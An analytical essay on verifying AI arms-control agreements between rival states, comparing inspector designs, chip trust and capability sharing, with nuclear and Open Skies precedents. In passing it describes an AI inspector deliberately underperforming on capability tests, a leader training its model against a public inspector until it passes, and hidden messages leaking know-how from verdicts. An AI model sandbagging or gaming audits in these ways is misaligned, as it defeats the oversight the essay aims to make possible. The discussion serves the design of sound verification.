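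### Each side brings its own inspector

Rivals have usually sent their own inspectors rather than sharing them. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short analysis on Uppsala University's website. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 were party-on-party: the parties inspected each other directly. In multilateral agreements the share was 53%, and existing outside organisations or bodies created by the treaty carried out the rest.

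The lagging party would bring its own inspector into a trusted cluster, the leader would load its new AI model there, and the cluster would output the inspector's verdict. The lagging party would gain no capability from the inspector's weights or answers, because it built the inspector. It would also know what the inspector was trained to do, so it would not have to fear a hidden function. The leader would still have to stop the inspector from leaking know-how through its verdicts, and it would have little chance to examine an inspector whose tests the lagging party wanted to keep secret.

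The arrangement suited older arms control because the instruments did not need to match the weapons. An inspector with a tape measure can measure an advanced missile as easily as a simple one. But a lagging party's AI inspector falls short of the floor whenever the lead is longer than the workable gap. The lagging party would have to undergo thorough inspections that it could not carry out in return, and it might well refuse those terms.

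The lagging party could still use its own weaker inspector to confirm violations found by a stronger one. Suppose a third party runs a strong inspector in the cluster and finds a prompt that makes the leader's model give forbidden help. The lagging party's inspector could run the same prompt in the cluster and confirm the result, so the lagging party wouldn't have to trust the strong inspector. If the strong inspector finds no violation, however, there is no result to repeat, and the lagging party still has to trust it.

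The historical data offer some support for calling in a third party when one side suspects cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out nine of 13 challenge verifications, which investigate suspected violations, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. But the sample is small and the challenges were concentrated in multilateral agreements, so they are weak evidence of what two rivals would accept between themselves.

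### A public model with more computing time

The parties could also base the inspector on an open-weight model that both can already run. The lagging party would gain nothing from the weights because it already has them, and it could train on the model's answers even without an agreement. Both sides could study the model for as long as they liked, and it would be easier to meet Shumailov and colleagues' condition for fully checking what is running. The leader's know-how would still need protection, so the inspector would have to run in a trusted cluster and release only a verdict.

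Making the inspector strong enough is difficult. With published leads of four to nine months and a workable gap of two months, extra computing time would have to make up for two to seven months of capability.

More computing time probably cannot make up for a weaker inspector on the hardest checks. Bricken and colleagues raised their agent's success rate from 13% to 42% by pooling many runs, but four independent attempts would have done about as well. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so each further copy adds less. If the model cannot find a certain kind of flaw at all, more runs will not help.

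More attempts also produce more false alarms. If each run has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false report in 100 runs is 87%. Extra computing time is therefore most useful where the inspector can easily confirm a finding, for example by running suspicious code, and much less useful for guessing at a model's aims.

A public inspector has another weakness. Shumailov and colleagues warn that adversaries can study an open model in private and work out inputs that fool it. A leader could download the inspector and keep retraining its own model until it passed inspection. The best defence may be to keep some of the inspection secret. Harack and colleagues recommend an open verification system with secret tests. The lagging party could go further and privately train its copy of the inspector to look for particular violations. This would not transfer capability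 from the leader, because the additions would be the lagging party's own work. But the leader would then be letting in software it had not seen, much as it would with a fully separate inspector.

### An agreed cap on the instrument

Alternatively, the parties can openly accept a weaker inspector and write its limits into the agreement. The best-known precedent is the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, which NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact signed in 1992. It limits ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Infrared sensors are limited to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres.

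Members may use only sensors that every other member could buy, so a flight doesn't give one country a secret advantage or expose secret technology. Before a flight, the country to be flown over can inspect the aircraft and its sensors to check that they match what the members approved.

Rivals could apply these rules to an AI inspector by capping its score on a set of capability tests, making the same inspector available to both sides, and letting each side examine it before every inspection. If the cap were no higher than the score of the lagging party's best system, owning the inspector would give that party nothing new. The leader would still need a trusted cluster to protect its model and know-how.

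A cap could also help the parties avoid a deadlock like the one over test-ban inspections in 1963. Once both sides accept a cap, neither can keep demanding a stronger inspector each time someone thinks of a new way to cheat.

However, the comparison fails because AI models keep improving, so a fixed cap on the inspector's capability would soon leave it too weak to audit the leader. A camera limit can remain useful for decades because tanks do not keep getting harder to photograph. The parties could let the cap rise with the best open-weight model, but that would help only if the leader's models stayed close enough to that level for the inspector to audit them.

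AI capability is much harder to measure than a camera's resolution, which members can check by photographing a test pattern on the ground. An AI inspector could also deliberately underperform on the tests that set its capability cap, so the parties would have to audit it for this before using it.

Open Skies also sets a minimum flying height for each sensor, because flying lower would reveal more detail than the treaty allows. Rivals could similarly limit an inspector's running time, tools or output. These limits would work inside a trusted cluster, but anyone with a copy of the weights could ignore them.

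The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, even though neither could gain much by copying the other's cameras. Solving the transfer problem would not be enough by itself to keep an agreement in force.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

All of these designs depend on chips, and a chip can have a hidden function just as a model can. The problem is most obvious with confidential computing. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, whose signing key makes the certificates believable. China would have to trust an American company such as Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust Huawei. A manufacturer that misused its key, perhaps under pressure from its government, could certify an inspection that never took place.

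The parties cannot fully verify the chips by inspecting them. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. The parties could take apart a random sample to gain some assurance about the rest, but Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

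The trusted cluster partly avoids the problem, because the inspecting side uses chips from its own suppliers to get a result it can trust, while the inspected side relies on the sealed room to keep its secrets. But the leader's software then has to run on its rival's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side could convert its code. The alternative is to imitate one kind of chip in software on another, which one of their interviewees estimated would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

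The parties could also run the same computation on chips from two suppliers and compare the results. A hidden function in one chip would show up as a disagreement, unless both suppliers had planted the same one. This should work well for short calculations, but long investigations are harder to compare because small rounding differences can lead two copies of a model to choose different words and then different tests. For these, the parties could have the second set of chips check the first set's recorded steps one at a time, allowing differences within an agreed margin.

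Harack and colleagues put more hope in simple devices outside the AI chips. Unlike the chips, these don't need the newest manufacturing methods, so rivals could make them together in an older type of factory or test them thoroughly afterwards. Some would sit in a data centre's network and record commitments to the data that passes through. A similar device at the exit of a trusted cluster could let through only one bit per inspection. The leader would then have much less to fear from an untrusted chip inside, though the device could not show that the chip had computed the right verdict.

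The two groups differ somewhat on how soon this could work. Harack and colleagues think focused effort might produce the simple devices in as little as several months, and a system for checking work in data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues also expect verification to become possible, but they stress that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and they list building small trusted clusters among the remaining challenges. Their caution seems more appropriate for a shared inspector, because the cluster would have to protect a frontier model and a powerful auditor from one of the two parties guarding it.

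### Choosing and combining designs

Rivals could combine these designs. They could use their own inspectors, or a public one, for routine checks and bring a strong inspector into a trusted cluster only for the rest. Thieves would have far fewer chances to steal a strong inspector that spends a week a year in the cluster than one that stays there permanently.

The table assumes that the leader is more than one workable gap ahead.

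| Design | Weights | Answers | Know-how | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster that releases only a verdict | Protected while the room stays sealed | Almost none leave | Mostly protected | Theft or seizure; the lagging party can't rule out a hidden function |
| Capable model as trusted third party | Protected while the hardware holds, but full checking needs an open model | Almost none with yes-or-no output; many with free text | Mostly protected with yes-or-no output | Breached hardware; no chip maker that both sides trust |
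| Each side brings its own inspector | Nothing new to transfer | Nothing new to transfer | At risk from hidden messages | Too weak to audit the leader |
| Public model with more computing time | Nothing new to transfer | Nothing new to transfer | Protected only inside a trusted cluster | Probably too weak for hidden aims; the leader can practise against it |
| Agreed cap on the inspector | Nothing new if the cap is no higher than the lagging party's best system | Nothing new under the same cap | Protected only inside a trusted cluster | The leader's models outgrow the cap; capability is hard to measure |

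## Giving the lagging party capability on purpose

Trusted clusters and capped inspectors keep the leader's capability away from the lagging party. Another view is that the leader should deliberately share some of it as one concession in an agreement, because the lagging party needs a reason to accept limits that would otherwise preserve its lag. China already objects to such limits. A smaller lead should also make it easier to agree on an audit.

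The bargaining model supports only part of this. In the earlier example, with a six-month lead, a two-month workable gap and a leak rate of a quarter, the inspector is four months ahead of the lagging party's best system. As a result, the leader loses one month of its lead, and the lagging party can't check the inspector for hidden functions.

If the leader first gives away two months of capability, the inspector is only two months ahead and the lagging party can check it. But the leader loses two and a half months of its lead, two through the gift and half a month through leakage. Unless everything leaks anyway, each month given away reduces the lead by more than the leakage it prevents. A gift can therefore solve the lagging party's trust problem, but only if the agreement is valuable enough for the leader to accept the larger loss.

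The leader could try to share a capability that does little to reduce its lead. It would probably rather share help with medical research than skill at finding software flaws, but help with medical research would do almost nothing to help the lagging party check an inspector.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

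They think AI safety techniques could be similar. For example, a state might share a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as sharing it revealed no commercial or military secrets. Sheehan likewise proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability.

However, a safety technique for AI can also make a model perform better, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion any larger. Bucknall and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can improve both safety and performance.

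The locks are also weak evidence that a gift can persuade a rival to show restraint, because the United States shared the designs so that the Soviet Union would use them, whether or not it gave anything in return. A leading party may well share parts of an inspection system, such as methods for securing a model's weights, for the same reason, but it would need a different reason to share the inspector.

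### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan offered the Soviet Union something much closer to a strong inspector. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to build defences against ballistic missiles, partly in space. The Soviet Union was the lagging party. It trailed in most of the key technologies and had little confidence that it could compete directly over the next decade, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* (1987).

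In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the space-based defences. Poindexter told Reagan the following summer, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that officials from several agencies had studied the idea and considered it unsuitable. Depending on the details, joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly bypass the defences or teach it how to build countermeasures. The leading party would have the same two worries about a shared AI inspector.

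The officials also drew up criteria for judging other proposals, which ranged from sharing research results to sharing the defence technology itself. A proposal had to fit American policy on technology transfer, protect intelligence sources, resist countermeasures and show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority. It is difficult to see how a proposal could meet all of these criteria, because the restrictions that would protect American technology would also give the Soviet Union reason to doubt the offer.

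Reagan made the offer anyway, to Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record, shows him proposing a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so he did not expect it to give away its most advanced technology.

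Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he argued the next morning that sharing was in America's interest, because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. Gorbachev instead asked both countries to stay in the treaty limiting missile defences for at least ten years and to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused to restrict SDI like this, and the summit ended without an agreement.

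Gorbachev had reason to reject the offer even if he believed it, since accepting would have meant agreeing to the defences he was trying to limit. But his doubts seem to have been at least partly sincere. The Nuclear Museum notes that he had found an earlier version unconvincing too. Reagan was promising to share technology that did not yet exist, and future presidents would have had to keep the promise.

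The United States would face similar doubts if it promised China advanced AI in return for accepting limits. China might reasonably ask why a country that restricts its access to rented chips would later give it something more valuable. Delivering a small amount at the start would probably convince China more than a large promise would.

### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of states exchanging technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states able to help them develop it promised to do so. This exchange is risky because reactors and trained physicists can also help a weapons programme.

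In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country gave another civilian nuclear help. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann argues that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

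Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower group of transfers he calls sensitive, such as help building plants that can make bomb material. He found that they were an important factor in which states acquired nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's results suggest that other transfers are dangerous too, so suppliers could not make sharing safe by withholding only the sensitive ones.

The same disagreement matters for AI. If the main danger comes from weights and training methods, a leader could share many other things at little risk. But if any close cooperation gives the lagging party useful experience, the leader may have nothing to offer that is both safe and valuable to that party.

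Other researchers doubt that the nuclear transfers made so much difference. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, report that including more comprehensive measures of a state's capacity overturns Kroenig's result. A country with strong industry may be more likely to receive help and also more able to build a bomb without it. In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues also responded to Fuhrmann's article. Another possible problem with both findings is that a government already planning a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help as cover.

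Even if Fuhrmann is right that civilian nuclear help makes a bomb more likely, the likelihood was low to begin with. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than have received civilian help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian programmes usually don't end in weapons. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment may also have more to lose from sanctions, so help can discourage cheating as well as make it easier.

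It is unclear how much of this applies to a leader and its main rival. Suppliers of civilian nuclear technology have mostly used it to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Kroenig finds in *Exporting the Bomb* that states are more likely to provide sensitive nuclear help when it would constrain an enemy, and less likely when it would threaten themselves. An AI leader that gave capability to its closest competitor would be doing what nuclear suppliers usually avoided. The competitor would also already have advanced AI, so the transfer would speed up an existing programme instead of making a new one possible.

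### What an AI leader could share

A leader could compensate a lagging party in several ways. Money would be simplest, though a rival could spend it on chips. The table lists some alternatives, with judgements inferred from how capability passes between AI systems.

| What the leader shares | What the lagging party gains | What the leader can later withhold | Help in checking an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
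| Finished services, such as drug candidates or weather forecasts | Economic and health benefits, but little AI skill | Future services | Almost none |
| Computing time in the leader's data centres | The ability to train and run its own models without owning the chips | Future time, but not the models it has already trained | Some, if it trains better auditors |
| Remote use of a strong model | Useful work, and answers to train on | Future answers | Some, though it would have to trust the leader's model |
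| Audit methods and practice models with planted flaws | Skill at finding hidden behaviour | Nothing already delivered | Probably a good deal |
| Weights | Everything the model can do | Nothing | Possibly the most, but at the highest cost to the leader |

The leader could attach conditions to any of these, such as passing regular inspections. It could enforce a ban on military use or distillation only where the work ran on the leader's own computers, and even there imperfectly.

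Finished services seem the safest thing for the leader to offer. If the leader's model designs a promising drug, the lagging party receives the drug's structure but not the thousands of pages of reasoning that produced it. But a government worried about falling behind in AI itself might not consider cheaper medicines a fair exchange. Audit methods are the best candidate for making an inspector acceptable, because they help the lagging party check it without giving that party a strong model. They would also show the lagging party how to hide violations from audits, so the leader would have to decide whether its own inspections would still catch them.

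### Whether a stronger rival would race harder

One objection to any gift is that it could intensify the race the agreement is supposed to slow. A rival a year behind may see little chance of overtaking the leader, while a rival a month behind may think a short burst of effort would be enough. The leader might then feel it has to speed up too.

A rival that stays far behind may look for other ways to compete. In Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build missile defences like America's and that its response would be "asymmetrical". The CIA listed anti-satellite weapons, improved ballistic missiles, bombers and cruise missiles among the programmes Moscow was pursuing. An AI rival that could not match the leader's models might likewise try to steal them or attack the data centres that run them. It might also skip safety tests to catch up.

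The size of the lead probably matters less than whether the agreement limits what both sides do next. Giving capability to a rival that remains free to build on it is hard to defend on safety grounds. If checks can confirm that neither side is training beyond an agreed level, a smaller lead gives the rival less opportunity to race. But a more capable rival would also need less time to break out of the agreement, so the checks would have to find violations sooner.

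### Whether the leader should keep its lead for safety work

Others argue that the lead is valuable because it gives the leader time. By Amodei's reasoning, a leader six months ahead could pause alone for six months. If it gave away two months of its lead, it could pause for only four.

The reply is that an agreement could allow a much longer pause by stopping both sides. Suppose the gift secures an agreement to pause for a year. If the agreement lasts, the leader gets 12 months for safety work. If it collapses immediately, the leader still has a four-month lead and can pause alone for that long. So if the agreement has more than a one-in-four chance of lasting, the gift gives the leader more time on average than keeping its full six-month lead would.

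This calculation assumes that each month of a pause is equally useful and that the leader would notice a collapse at once. If the rival could cheat unnoticed for four months, the leader might have no time left when it found out, and the agreement would then need at least an even chance of lasting. The argument for keeping the lead also depends on a weak assumption, that the leader would slow down. If the leader kept extending its lead instead, it would gain no extra time for safety work.

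### When a gift outlasts the agreement

The most serious objection is that a leader cannot take back capability it has handed over, while the lagging party can stop complying at any time. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its scientists kept what they had learned when it left the treaty, and AI weights would be even easier to keep.

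Providing capability in stages reduces this problem. Suppose the leader provides remote access to a strong model for a year, and the lagging party values each month of access at one unit and would gain five units from cheating. If the leader is certain to catch cheating and cut off access, the lagging party does better by complying as long as it has more than five months of access left. If the leader instead transferred the model's weights at the start, the lagging party would have no future access to lose by cheating.

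The incentive to comply disappears towards the end of the access period, so the parties would need to renew the access well before it ran out. The incentive also depends on how reliably the inspector detects cheating. If the leader had only a 50% chance of catching it, the lagging party would need more than ten months of access left for complying to be the better choice.

Remote access still permanently transfers some capability, because cutting off access does not undo any distillation that has already happened. The lagging party would also have to send its questions to the leader, which could reveal what the lagging party's scientists and officials were working on.

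The leader could cut off access even if the lagging party complied, and the Fable order would make China take that risk seriously. If the lagging party expected to lose half the promised access, it would value 12 months of access at six units, barely more than the five it could gain by cheating.

A neutral data centre could run the model and stop the service only after a failed inspection. Neither government could then end the bargain on its own without openly breaking it. But the leader's weights would be in a building that the lagging party helped to guard, and the lagging party's access would depend on an inspector it may not yet trust.
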